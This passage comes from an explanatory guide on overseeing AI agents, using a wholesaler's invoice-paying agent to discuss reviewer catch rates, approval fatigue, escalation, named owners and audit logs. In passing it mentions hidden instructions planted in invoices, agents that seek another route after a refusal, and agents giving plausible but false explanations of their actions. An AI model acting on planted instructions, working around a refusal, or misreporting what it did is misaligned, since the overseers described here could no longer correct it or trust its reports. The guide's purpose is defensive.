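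If the office manager and the bookkeeper would each miss such a fraud 30 per cent of the time (an illustrative rate), both would miss it 9 per cent of the time, but only if they judge independently. A bookkeeper who assumes the office manager has already checked, or who sees the supplier's name but no warning, adds very little.

Lonkar would keep the release of payments behind "maker-checker" controls, in which one person prepares a transaction and another approves it. The invoice agent can prepare payments for the bookkeeper to approve. But if the bookkeeper tells the agent to prepare a particular payment and then releases it, the bookkeeper has done both jobs through the agent, so someone else should release payments that the bookkeeper requested. For small payments, which the agent makes alone, the separation comes from the purchase order and the bank details, as long as different people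 control them and the agent can't change either.

The six agencies apply the principle to agents as well. They recommend separate agent roles for coordinating, reading and acting. They suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and want a person to approve high-stakes actions as well. But two agents that run on the same model may follow the same hidden instruction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a phone call to the supplier.

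### When no reviewer answers

A review point needs a rule for what happens when no one responds. If the software approved requests after an hour without an answer, an attacker could get one approved by sending it at night. IMDA recommends denying the action by default when reviewers are unreachable, and also when an agent attempts something new for which the company has no approval policy. The six agencies want agents to stop and escalate in uncertain situations.

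For a $5,000 invoice that arrives while the bookkeeper is away, the wholesaler could set up the following sequence:

1. The payment stays a draft, and the agent carries on matching other invoices. The agencies call this graceful degradation, meaning that part of the system keeps working when another part cannot.
2. The software sends the bookkeeper a reminder, then passes the request to a stand-in whom the company has chosen beforehand. The agent may not pick its own reviewer.
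3. The request expires after five working days. The agent then has to prepare a new one, because someone may have changed or cancelled the order.
4. The expired request goes on a list that a person must clear. Lonkar recommends limiting automatic retries and giving each failed case a reference number, so that it doesn't vanish or repeat forever.

The stand-in should not be the office manager, who changes the bank details. Otherwise the separation of duties would disappear whenever the bookkeeper went on holiday.

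Refusing by default may lead a supplier to charge a late fee or hold back the next delivery, and staff may press for automatic approval after the first such incident. The wholesaler can reduce the problem by having the agent prepare payments several days before they are due. It should not create a faster route for requests marked urgent, because a fraudster can mark a fake invoice urgent too.

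## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The wholesaler's $400 limit assumes that the bookkeeper notices 70 per cent of wrong payments. Recent experiments suggest this is optimistic. People who checked an agent's actions or results caught 14 to 60 per cent of the problems researchers had planted, depending on the task. Companies still rely heavily on such checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which depend mainly on human evaluation.

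### Experiments with planted errors

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which the company hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one of these requests with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Tiredness therefore explains only part of the result, since about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

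The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to care than an employee would. Anthropic also published the figures to justify replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

People do only somewhat better when they examine finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to help. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants fixed 28 of these 71 defects (39 per cent). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some had run general checks that could not have exposed the defect. Participants readily noticed a problem when the automatic checks visibly failed.

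The success rate also ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the easiest. A reviewer's catch rate varies by task, so the wholesaler's bookkeeper may be good at spotting a wrong amount but poor at spotting a duplicate invoice.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that operates a web browser. In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a large technology company used it for everyday tasks. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and the people and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Another was to order a pizza. One participant added two side dishes and believed the agent's log, which showed three items in the basket when there were only two.

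*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested 113 people with no software background as they supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones. But some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Thirty of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were away.

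The lowest detection rate was 8.6 per cent, in *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing between job applicants, with help from an agent that someone had secretly manipulated. The participants were trying to finish a task rather than review the agent, so the result is better evidence about unprompted suspicion than about formal approval. It is still relevant to the wholesaler, because nobody will tell the bookkeeper which invoice contains hidden instructions.

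### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias and approval fatigue can both lead reviewers to approve errors carelessly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes, even when there is evidence against it. For example, a bookkeeper sees that the invoice and the order disagree but assumes the agent had a reason. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests, as when a bookkeeper approves the invoice without opening the order.

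Automation bias was studied long before AI agents existed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces the concept to Mosier, whose research with Skitka in the 1990s concerned automated aids such as those in aircraft cockpits. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions do not prevent it. They linked complacency, a related lapse in monitoring, to handling several tasks at once. Later experiments also found automation bias in people with only one task, possibly because the checking itself was complicated. Letting reviewers work without other tasks might therefore help, but it probably would not be enough.

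A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments on people working with AI. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues note that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the people were already better than the AI. This is a reason to give reviewers the questions they can answer better than the agent, such as whether the company wanted the goods.

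Research since then has not settled how strong the bias is among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in the studies that gave experts a task from their own work, including all four that found no bias.

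A trial with pathologists is similarly encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that AI assistance made diagnoses more accurate overall, and that pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to the patient's detriment in only 0.2 per cent of assisted observations. But that percentage is of all assisted observations, including the many in which the AI may have been right. The wholesaler needs to know what share of the AI's errors its bookkeeper will catch, and the figure does not show that share for the pathologists.

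### Approval in everyday work

In an experiment, researchers can plant an error and count the reviewers who miss it. Usage data come from real work, but nobody knows which approved actions were wrong. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent.

A high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless, because most requests should be approved. If 1 per cent of the wholesaler's 600 monthly payments are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 594 of them. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the errors approves about 596, and one who catches 30 per cent approves about 598. A reviewer who never looks approves all 600, which is an approval rate only one percentage point higher than the perfect reviewer's.

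More telling evidence comes from Claude Code, whose users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they can push back when they have something to judge. However, users may also reject a safe plan because they want the task done differently, which could explain the gap.

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions because they more often let the agent run on automatic approval. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, which relays another study by the company, puts full automatic approval at about 20 per cent of sessions among new users and over 40 per cent among experienced ones. Yet experienced users interrupt the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners, according to a repost of the study, The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in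 practice* (2026). They seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of approving actions in advance. That can work for code on a developer's own computer, where the developer can often restore an earlier version. It would work badly for payments, because an interruption after the money has left comes too late.

The best field evidence on how reviewers change over time comes from open-source software, where anyone can propose a change to a program and a reviewer decides whether to accept it. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second half. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22 per cent from their earliest reviews to their latest. The proposed changes had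 not become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months.

Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit under a growing workload, but they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved during 2025, reviewers were right to approve more and had less to comment on. Against the overall trend, 28 per cent of the reviewers became stricter. Even at the end, these reviewers approved far less than Claude Code's users do, perhaps because reviewers on a public project see a whole change and have no obligation to accept it.

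Incident reports and interviews help explain why people approve requests without checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, including some of the same 80, the request did not show what the action would do. In one of them, the agent asked only for permission to run a set-up script, and the dangerous part was inside the script. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped review when a deadline was close. A company that sees only their approvals could easily conclude that they trusted the agent when they were in a hurry.

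### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

If reviewers miss this much, a rule that requires human review may do harm. Ben Green argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 such policies. He claims that people generally cannot notice and correct faulty recommendations as the policies require, but that the policies still make faulty systems look acceptable. An agency can adopt an algorithm too unreliable to run alone, point to the official who signs off its results, and blame that official for failures they could not have prevented.

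Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works before adopting it. The public would then be able to review and approve that justification.

One objection is that the evidence against reviewers comes largely from unrealistic tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the whole field on this point, saying that most work is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The pathologists and other experts did better than Green's first claim would suggest. Another objection is that removing the reviewer does not fix the algorithm. If the agency is going to use it anyway, a reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors is better than none, and anyone the system treats unfairly needs a person to appeal to.

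These objections support keeping reviewers, but they don't rebut Green's point about legitimacy. If the wholesaler found that its agent got 10 per cent of payments wrong, adding a bookkeeper who catches 70 per cent of those errors would still leave 3 per cent of payments wrong. That is three times the illustrative 1 per cent error rate without any review. The company should fix or disconnect the agent. It should also be suspicious of any proposal to widen the agent's permissions on the ground that "a person checks everything", unless someone has measured how well that person checks. The owner can insist on that measurement, even though a private company has no public vote on its software.

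### What makes review work better

The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test supports sending reviewers fewer requests, but a controlled comparison found no improvement. In the simulated day with 18 actions, an automated reviewer handled eight harmless actions for one group and passed on the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the task. Participants in this group approved 46 per cent of those seven, compared with 40 per cent among people who saw all 18 requests.

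A third group, who had written standing rules beforehand, saw about 11 requests each and approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions that reached them. The rules settled little in advance, because participants chose "ask me" for 114 of the 140 rules. Participants spent only about two minutes making decisions, so the exercise could not show any benefit of having fewer requests over a long working day. It does suggest that reducing the number of requests will not make people better at judging those that remain.

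#### What the request should contain

Tencent's coding assistant, CodeBuddy, combines fewer requests with plainer ones. IMDA describes its design:

- An approval to edit files lasts for one session, and the next session needs a new one. An approval for a type of command can be permanent within a project.
- Each user or organisation can loosen the default for a low-risk project, such as an internal documentation site, and tighten it for one with access to live systems or passwords.
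- When the assistant proposes a complicated command, it explains the effect in ordinary language. For a database backup, the explanation tells the developer that the command will make a compressed copy, ask for the database password and leave the original data unchanged.

The last feature would have helped with the set-up script, if the explanation covered what was in the script. The permanent approvals are riskier, because a developer who accepts a command once may never see it again unless Tencent's monitoring flags it. Tencent does not report how many bad commands its developers now refuse.

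Clearer presentation has had disappointing results where researchers tested it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a screen that lists the requirements of a task, the assumptions the agent made and the evidence for each. Among 12 people tested, accuracy was 77 per cent with the new screen and 73 per cent with the old one, too small a difference to mean much. With the new screen, people who found an error did so about 40 seconds sooner, but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. In the earlier studies, participants often explained a mistaken approval by saying that the agent's steps looked reasonable, and a neat summary of those steps can make this worse.

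What the participants lacked was evidence that did not come from the agent. The basket would have settled the question of the pizza order. The wholesaler's software can therefore fill in the request from the order and delivery records. For a supplier that delivered 90 of the 100 lamps on an order (illustrative figures), the request might read:

```
Pay Northgate Lighting $5,000?

Ordered:      100 lamps at $50     (purchase order)
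Delivered:     90 lamps            (warehouse record)
Invoiced:     100 lamps, $5,000    (supplier's invoice)
Bank account: unchanged since March

If you approve, the money leaves at 4 pm and we would
have to ask the supplier to return it.

[Approve]   [Change amount]   [Reject]
```

The invoice matches the order, so a request showing only "matches purchase order" would be true but would lead the bookkeeper to overpay by $500. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends that requests show whether an action is recoverable. Nobody has tested this layout, and it could fail in the same way as the checklist.

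#### Time, expertise and the power to refuse

Participants in the programming study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. More time probably helps, but the comparison overstates the benefit because repairing a defect also takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed results on whether time pressure increases automation bias.

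In the same study, beginners fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no difference. A small company should therefore choose a reviewer who knows its suppliers over the person keenest on AI. However, Li and colleagues found that technical experts were sometimes easier to deceive, because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its content. Their analysis supports warnings that interrupt the work and are quick to check.

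The strongest experimental evidence comes from a randomised study, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the paper on that study, adds that people with a favourable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they "corrected" some answers that were right.

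The bookkeeper will therefore approve more if the approval screen takes one click to approve but requires a form to reject. IMDA suggests asking for a written justification before a person approves or rejects a high-risk action. The company should require this for both approvals and rejections, or only for approvals.

Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, and none of these experiments tested what happens when they lack it. At the wholesaler, a bookkeeper whose manager complains about every delayed payment will learn to stop delaying them. The software can also undermine a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the bookkeeper rejects a $5,000 payment, the policy check should block any other payment for the same invoice until a person reopens the invoice.

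An automated check can supplement the reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier, a model that judges each proposed command, blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands the testers faced. It did less well in an earlier evaluation, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For the wholesaler, such a check could flag odd invoices for the bookkeeper, but it should not release large payments in the bookkeeper's place.

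### How much should the bookkeeper review?

The wholesaler can compare reviewing every invoice with reviewing only the large ones. Without any review, it would lose $960 a month on small invoices and $6,000 on large ones, assuming a 1 per cent error rate and no recovery of the money. Suppose a bookkeeper who checks all 600 invoices gets tired and catches 30 per cent of the errors, while one who checks only the 120 large invoices catches 70 per cent. The figures are illustrative.

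| | Hours | Losses that remain | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | $6,960 | $0 | $6,960 |
| All 600, catching 30% | 50 | $4,872 | $1,800 | $6,672 |
| All 600, catching 70% | 50 | $2,088 | $1,800 | $3,888 |
| The 120 large ones, catching 70% | 10 | $2,760 | $360 | $3,120 |

A tired bookkeeper who reviews every invoice saves the company only $288 a month compared with no review, while checking a fifth of the invoices saves $3,840.

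No study has measured a bookkeeper's catch rate falling from 70 to 30 per cent, so the third row assumes that it stays at 70 per cent. Reviewing all 600 invoices would then leave smaller losses than reviewing only the 120 large ones, but the extra 40 hours would cost more than they saved. To match the $3,120 total for the large invoices alone, the bookkeeper would have to catch 81 per cent of the errors in all 600. Reviewing only the large invoices would remain cheaper than a tired bookkeeper's review of everything even if the catch rate on them fell to about 11 per cent. The ranking is therefore fairly safe, but the savings depend on the catch rate. At 39 per cent, the share of hidden defects that the programmers fixed, checking the large invoices would save $1,980 a month instead of $3,840.

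The amount of review also depends on the agent the company buys. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. A wholesaler comparing two invoice agents should ask how much checking each needs, as well as how often each is right.

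### How to measure a reviewer

Asking the bookkeeper how the reviews are going will not help much, because the programmers were confident even when they missed defects. IMDA recommends tracking override rates and response times, and auditing reviewers regularly. A business can measure the catch rate more directly by planting errors and counting how many the reviewer finds.

The override rate is the share of proposed actions that the reviewer rejects or changes. IMDA treats a low rate as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, but the rate is hard to interpret when there are few actions to review. With 120 large invoices a month and a 1 per cent error rate, there is about a 30 per cent chance that a month contains no errors (0.99^120 ≈ 0.30), in which case a perfect reviewer would override nothing. The chance of no errors in six months, or 720 invoices, is below 0.1 per cent, so if the bookkeeper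 overrides nothing in that time, either the agent makes far fewer errors than the company thought or the bookkeeper is missing them.

Response times need similar care. If the bookkeeper approves a $5,000 payment four seconds after opening it, nobody has compared it with the order. But response time should be measured from when the bookkeeper opens the request, not from when it arrives. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the number of comments fell while the median time from proposal to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because the proposals waited in a longer queue.

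IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ from everyone else's. A company with one bookkeeper can't do that, but it can compare the bookkeeper's decisions with their earlier ones. The programming study supports this approach. Comparing participants' ratings of their own thoroughness revealed little about who caught more errors, but people tended to catch more on tasks where they rated themselves more thorough than usual.

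A planted error is a false request that the company inserts to see whether the reviewer catches it. The wholesaler could run the test like this:

1. The owner tells the bookkeeper that test invoices will appear from time to time, but not when or what will be wrong with them.
2. Someone other than the bookkeeper prepares four a month, with different faults, such as a wrong amount, a short delivery, a duplicate or the wrong supplier.
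3. The software marks them invisibly, so that approving one cannot move money. Anthropic did the equivalent by changing only the text its testers saw, so that no approval could run a dangerous command.
4. After each decision, the bookkeeper learns the result, and the company removes the test from its accounts.

After five months, the bookkeeper has seen 20 planted errors. If they caught 14, the measured catch rate is 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 48 to 85 per cent. A catch rate at the lower end would raise the wholesaler's review threshold from $430 to about $620, and one at the upper end would lower it to about $350. Narrowing the interval to roughly ten points either side would take about 80 planted errors, or 20 months at this pace. Twenty errors are enough to distinguish a good reviewer from one who catches 30 per cent, but not a reviewer who catches 65 per cent from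 one who catches 75. Twenty is also too few to score the reviewer separately on each type of error.

The test will probably overstate how often the bookkeeper normally catches errors. Four planted errors a month raise the share of faulty requests from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent, and people who expect a test may look harder. Planting more errors would produce a result sooner but make the month even less typical.

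The company also should not expect the tests to keep the bookkeeper alert. In the programming study, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. *Bias in the Loop* found that the quality of the AI's first three suggestions had no effect on how people handled the next seven. Feedback may help more, since the programmers' success rate rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they saw their first-round results. However, everyone received that feedback, so practice could also explain the gain.

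If the bookkeeper catches only 6 of 20, the company should first examine the task it set. It can shorten the queue, add the delivery record to the request or set aside an uninterrupted hour, then run the test again. If the score stays low, the company should stop counting the approval as a safeguard and tighten the agent's limits.

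## Who is accountable when no one is watching?

If the bookkeeper catches only 6 of 20 planted errors, somebody at the wholesaler has to see that result and tighten the agent's limits. That is the job of the named owner, the one person who answers for an agent's purpose, limits and results and has the authority to stop it. The owner matters most during an unattended run, when the agent acts without a person following its work. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company in IMDA's case studies, runs 26 agents this way around the clock on jobs such as fixing network problems.

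### Four roles in one payment

In a hypothetical case from an opinion piece on the technology news site ITWeb, an agent refunds a customer who missed the refund deadline and never returned the item. The company then has to work out who is accountable for the refund. It could be whoever set up the agent, whoever gave it access to payments, or the manager who agreed to let it run. This is easier to decide if the company has separated four roles beforehand.

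| Role | What this person does | At the wholesaler (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner | Decides the agent's purpose and limits and can stop it | Operations manager |
| Person who configures the agent | Turns those limits into software settings | Outside IT contractor |
| Reviewer | Approves, edits or rejects a proposed action | Bookkeeper |
| User | Starts a task | Bookkeeper |

Suppose the wholesaler pays Northgate Lighting $5,000 for 100 lamps when only 90 arrived. If the approval screen showed the delivery record and the bookkeeper approved the payment anyway, the bookkeeper made the mistake as reviewer. If the screen left out the record because the operations manager never asked for it, the manager made the mistake as owner. If the manager asked for the record and the contractor forgot to add it, the contractor is at fault. If the bookkeeper told the agent to pay before the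 warehouse had counted the lamps, the bookkeeper made the mistake as user.

In all four cases, the operations manager is the owner and answers for the result, even when somebody else caused it. The manager has to make sure that the $500 comes back and that the same thing doesn't happen next month.

PwC Singapore, an accounting and consulting firm, told IMDA about a similar division. Its system uses three agents to draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports.

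- The use case owner confirms that the business needs the system, answers for its responsible use and makes sure that people oversee it.
- The technology risk team advises on controls, access rights and regulatory requirements.
- The AI Factory, PwC's in-house development group, builds and monitors the system and manages changes to the underlying model.
- The employees who use the system check and approve each draft before relying on it.

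PwC's users both start the task and review the result. This is PwC's own account, and it includes no error rates, no examples of something going wrong, and no information about who can switch the system off. Since a person reads every draft before using it, the case offers little guidance for an agent that pays invoices at night.

### Why "the team" and "the vendor" leave a gap

When a company makes a whole team responsible, each part of the team can reasonably assume that another part has dealt with a problem. ITWeb describes a technology team that thinks the business approved the agent's behaviour, while the business thinks the technology prevents anything inappropriate. At the wholesaler, the contractor might assume that the operations manager wanted payments to go out overnight, and the operations manager might assume that the contractor had set up a warning.

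Software for managing agents can require a company to name someone accountable and still leave this gap. Microsoft Entra Agent ID, a product that gives agents their own identities, requires each agent to have a "sponsor", a business representative who is accountable for its purpose. In this product, an "owner" is an optional technical administrator, so the wholesaler would enter its named owner as the sponsor. But Microsoft allows up to 100 sponsors for one agent, and some can be groups whose members all have the same rights. A company could therefore enter its whole accounts department without anyone there expecting a call on Saturday night.

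The default sponsor can also be the wrong person. If someone creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, Microsoft's software usually makes that person the sponsor. At the wholesaler this could be the IT contractor, who knows the settings but not the suppliers. IMDA accepts a department as the accountable party for an agent's identity, but a 40-person company has no good reason to name a department when it can name a person.

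Naming the vendor as the accountable party doesn't work either, because the vendor knows its software but not which orders the wholesaler cancelled or how large a loss the wholesaler can bear. After the Vercel breach, Vercel and Context.ai each pointed to the other's part in it. A contract may oblige a vendor to pay for some losses, but somebody at the wholesaler still has to stop the agent.

### What the owner needs

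An owner needs to know how the work is done. The operations manager doesn't have to understand language models but should know, for example, which suppliers send their invoices before the goods arrive. ITWeb suggests asking the person responsible for the process whether they would be comfortable explaining and defending what the agent is allowed to do. The operations manager should be the one who chose the $400 limit and should be able to explain it.

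The owner also needs time. Checking a sample of 48 small payments takes four hours a month, and preparing planted errors and reading alerts might take another two. The agent saves the bookkeeper 40 hours a month on small invoices, so the company can spare these six hours. But if it adds them to a full workload, the owner will probably drop the checks first.

A budget matters because most fixes cost money. Suppose the operations manager notices that the approval screen omits deliveries, and the contractor would charge $600 to add them. An owner who can't spend that much has to accept the fault or stop the agent.

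The owner must be able to stop the agent immediately, without anyone else's help. In Microsoft's product, a sponsor can disable an agent but cannot change its technical settings. Disabling the agent prevents it from getting new access tokens, according to *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation. The same change clarified that a sponsor cannot turn the agent back on and has to ask a technical owner or an administrator. This is sensible because stopping an agent by mistake loses some hours of work, while restarting a faulty one could do much more harm.

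Because some applications accept an existing token until it expires, the wholesaler should also suspend the agent's payments in the accounting application.

An owner will hesitate to stop an agent if nobody else can do its work. IMDA warns that employees may lose the skills they would need if an agent became unavailable. The wholesaler could have the bookkeeper process one day's invoices by hand each month, so that stopping the agent remains a realistic option.

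### Saturday, 2 a.m.

Suppose the agent pays small invoices overnight, averaging 2.5 payments a night, and the accounting application cannot delay the payments for a same-day check. On Friday evening, a software update mistakenly reopens 60 cancelled orders. The suppliers' invoices for these orders, worth $200 each, are still in the mailbox because they had matched no open order. These figures are illustrative.

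1. **2:00 a.m.** The agent starts its scheduled run. The operations manager set its limits and the contractor entered them: known suppliers only, $400 per payment and $5,000 a day. The invoices now match open orders, so the policy check allows the payments.

2. **2:06 a.m.** The agent makes its tenth payment, for a total of $2,000. Ordinary software counts the payments, and ten in one night is the threshold for an alert. The software suspends the agent's permission to pay.

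3. **2:07 a.m.** The software phones the operations manager. If there is no answer within 15 minutes, it phones the office manager, who is the deputy.

4. **If nobody responds,** payments stay suspended, just as a request that no reviewer answers counts as refused. The agent can continue to match invoices, because this moves no money.

5. **If somebody responds,** the operations manager or the deputy can disable the agent's identity from a phone. The contractor can also revoke its tokens if there are signs of theft.

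6. **Monday, 9 a.m.** The operations manager reports the incident to the managing director and takes charge of the repair. The bookkeeper lists the ten payments and asks the suppliers to return the money. The contractor corrects the orders. The operations manager then decides whether the agent may pay invoices again.

Without the alert, the agent would have paid $5,000 on Saturday and another $5,000 on Sunday. The alert reduces the loss to $2,000, even if nobody answers the phone calls, because the software suspends payments before it contacts anyone.

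The response to an alert should depend on its severity. IMDA suggests leaving lower-priority alerts for a scheduled review, halting the agent for more serious ones, and having a way to shut it down and switch to a fallback after a catastrophic failure. At the wholesaler, one slightly unusual invoice can wait until Monday. Repeated attempts to open suppliers' bank details should disable the whole agent, since they may mean that someone has taken it over. IMDA also mentions using agents to monitor other agents, but a simple payment counter has the advantage that hidden text in an invoice cannot make it ignore a payment.

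A lower threshold limits the loss but causes more false alarms. If the overnight payments are independent of one another, a threshold of ten would cause a false alarm on about 0.03 per cent of nights, or once in ten years. A threshold of five would have cut the loss to $1,000, but it would cause a false alarm on about 11 per cent of nights, or 40 times a year, and the operations manager would soon mute the phone. Real invoices often arrive in batches, so false alarms would probably be more common than this at either threshold.

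The operations manager should also ask whether the agent needs to pay anyone at 2 a.m. It could match invoices overnight and start paying at nine on working days, when the bookkeeper is there to notice something odd. For a company of this size, that is probably better than relying on a phone call.

### A one-page accountability record

The wholesaler can record the arrangement on one page, which the owner, the deputy and the managing director sign. The names and details below are invented.

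| Field | Entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and pay those that match; no renewals or new suppliers |
| Agent identity | Its own account, which no person or other agent uses |
| Named owner | Helen Marsh, operations manager |
| Deputy | Paul Okoro, office manager; may stop the agent but not restart it or widen its limits |
| Configured by | The IT contractor, on the owner's written instruction |
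| Reviewer | The bookkeeper, for payments above $400; the managing director stands in |
| Users | The bookkeeper only; the owner sets the overnight schedule |
| Limits | $400 per payment without approval; $5,000 a day in total; known suppliers only |
| Worst weekend loss if every alert fails | $10,000 |
| Alerts | Ten payments in a night suspend further payments; the software calls the owner, then the deputy after 15 minutes |
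| How to stop it | Disable its identity, then suspend its payments in the accounting application |
| Work while it is stopped | The bookkeeper pays invoices by hand, starting with those due soonest |
| Audit log | In separate storage that the agent and the contractor cannot alter |
| Owner's time and budget | Six hours a month; up to $1,000 a month for fixes without further approval |
| Risks accepted | No same-day delay on small payments; accepted by the managing director on 1 December |
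| Next review | 1 March, when the permissions expire; earlier after an incident or a change of model |
| If the owner leaves | The managing director takes over that day; the agent makes no payments until a new owner signs this page |

The deputy's powers are narrow because the office manager changes suppliers' bank details. A deputy who could also raise the agent's limits could redirect a large payment without anyone else's help.

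The last field matters because software may replace the owner without anybody noticing. According to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*, when a sponsor leaves a company, the sponsor's manager automatically becomes the new sponsor. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that this happens silently unless the company sets up notifications. The manager would then be accountable for an agent they might never have heard of. Suspending payments until somebody signs the record makes some work for the wholesaler, but it forces the new owner to read the page.

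### Reconstructing what happened

On Monday morning, the operations manager has to find out why the agent paid ten invoices for cancelled orders. Shah and Kathrotia propose that each entry in an audit log include the time, who or what acted, the person responsible, any approval and how often the agent has used it, the inputs and outputs, and the results of any checks. The entry for the seventh payment might look like this:

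```
Time:         Saturday 02:04:17
Acted:        invoice agent, under its own identity
Started by:   overnight schedule, set by the operations manager
Permission:   small payments, expires 1 March
Approval:     none needed (below $400)
Read:         invoice 5531; order 2207, last changed Friday 18:42
              by the software update
Checks:       known supplier, yes; open order, yes;
              day's total $1,400, within limit
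Action:       paid $200 to supplier 118
Result:       accepted by the bank, reference 90417
```

The operations manager can tell from the "Read" line that the update reopened the order. If the log recorded only the payment, the agent, the contractor and the bookkeeper would all remain under suspicion.

The log also has to cover refused actions and changes to permissions. The payroll agent at Terminal 3 records every action its hardware blocks, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend logging each change to an agent's identity or privileges. If someone raised the wholesaler's daily cap on Thursday and lowered it again on Monday, the payment entries alone might not show who did it.

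Many existing logs fall short of this. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed agents' logs to check whether the agents had followed rules about the order of events. The logs rarely included approvals and never included times. They also cite a test on records of failures involving several agents, in which the best of the first three methods tried identified the step responsible in only 14.2 per cent of cases. The six agencies describe the same difficulty with payments. When planning, retrieval and payment agents each keep part of the record, nobody may be able to tell which one caused a wrong payment. The agencies recommend a single log for all exchanges between agents.

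Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the log. One safeguard is hash chaining, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone later changes $200 to $20, the code calculated from that entry no longer matches the code stored in the next entry. However, a person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later code, and Shah and Kathrotia leave this case out of their design. The wholesaler can make such a change detectable by sending the latest code to the managing director every night.

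Even a complete log can't reliably show who acted when accounts are shared. If the agent had used the bookkeeper's login, the entry for 2:04 a.m. would name the bookkeeper. A similar problem arises when several agents share one secret key, because anyone who steals it can impersonate any of them.

The operations manager could also ask the agent why it made the payments, but it might give a plausible but false answer, such as that the purchasing staff had reopened the orders. Like the PocketOS agent's confession, such an answer is weak evidence. IMDA cautions that even the reasoning a model writes out as it works may not faithfully explain its actions. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) calls an agent's explanation of itself "a post-hoc mirage" and argues that policymakers should accept only records that the surrounding software captured at the time.

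This goes slightly too far. Logs have gaps too, because tools may act outside the systems the company monitors. The agent's answer can still suggest where to look. The six agencies recommend comparing agents' reports with system logs. Here, the comparison would show that nobody in purchasing had touched the orders.

### Blame without control, and control without blame

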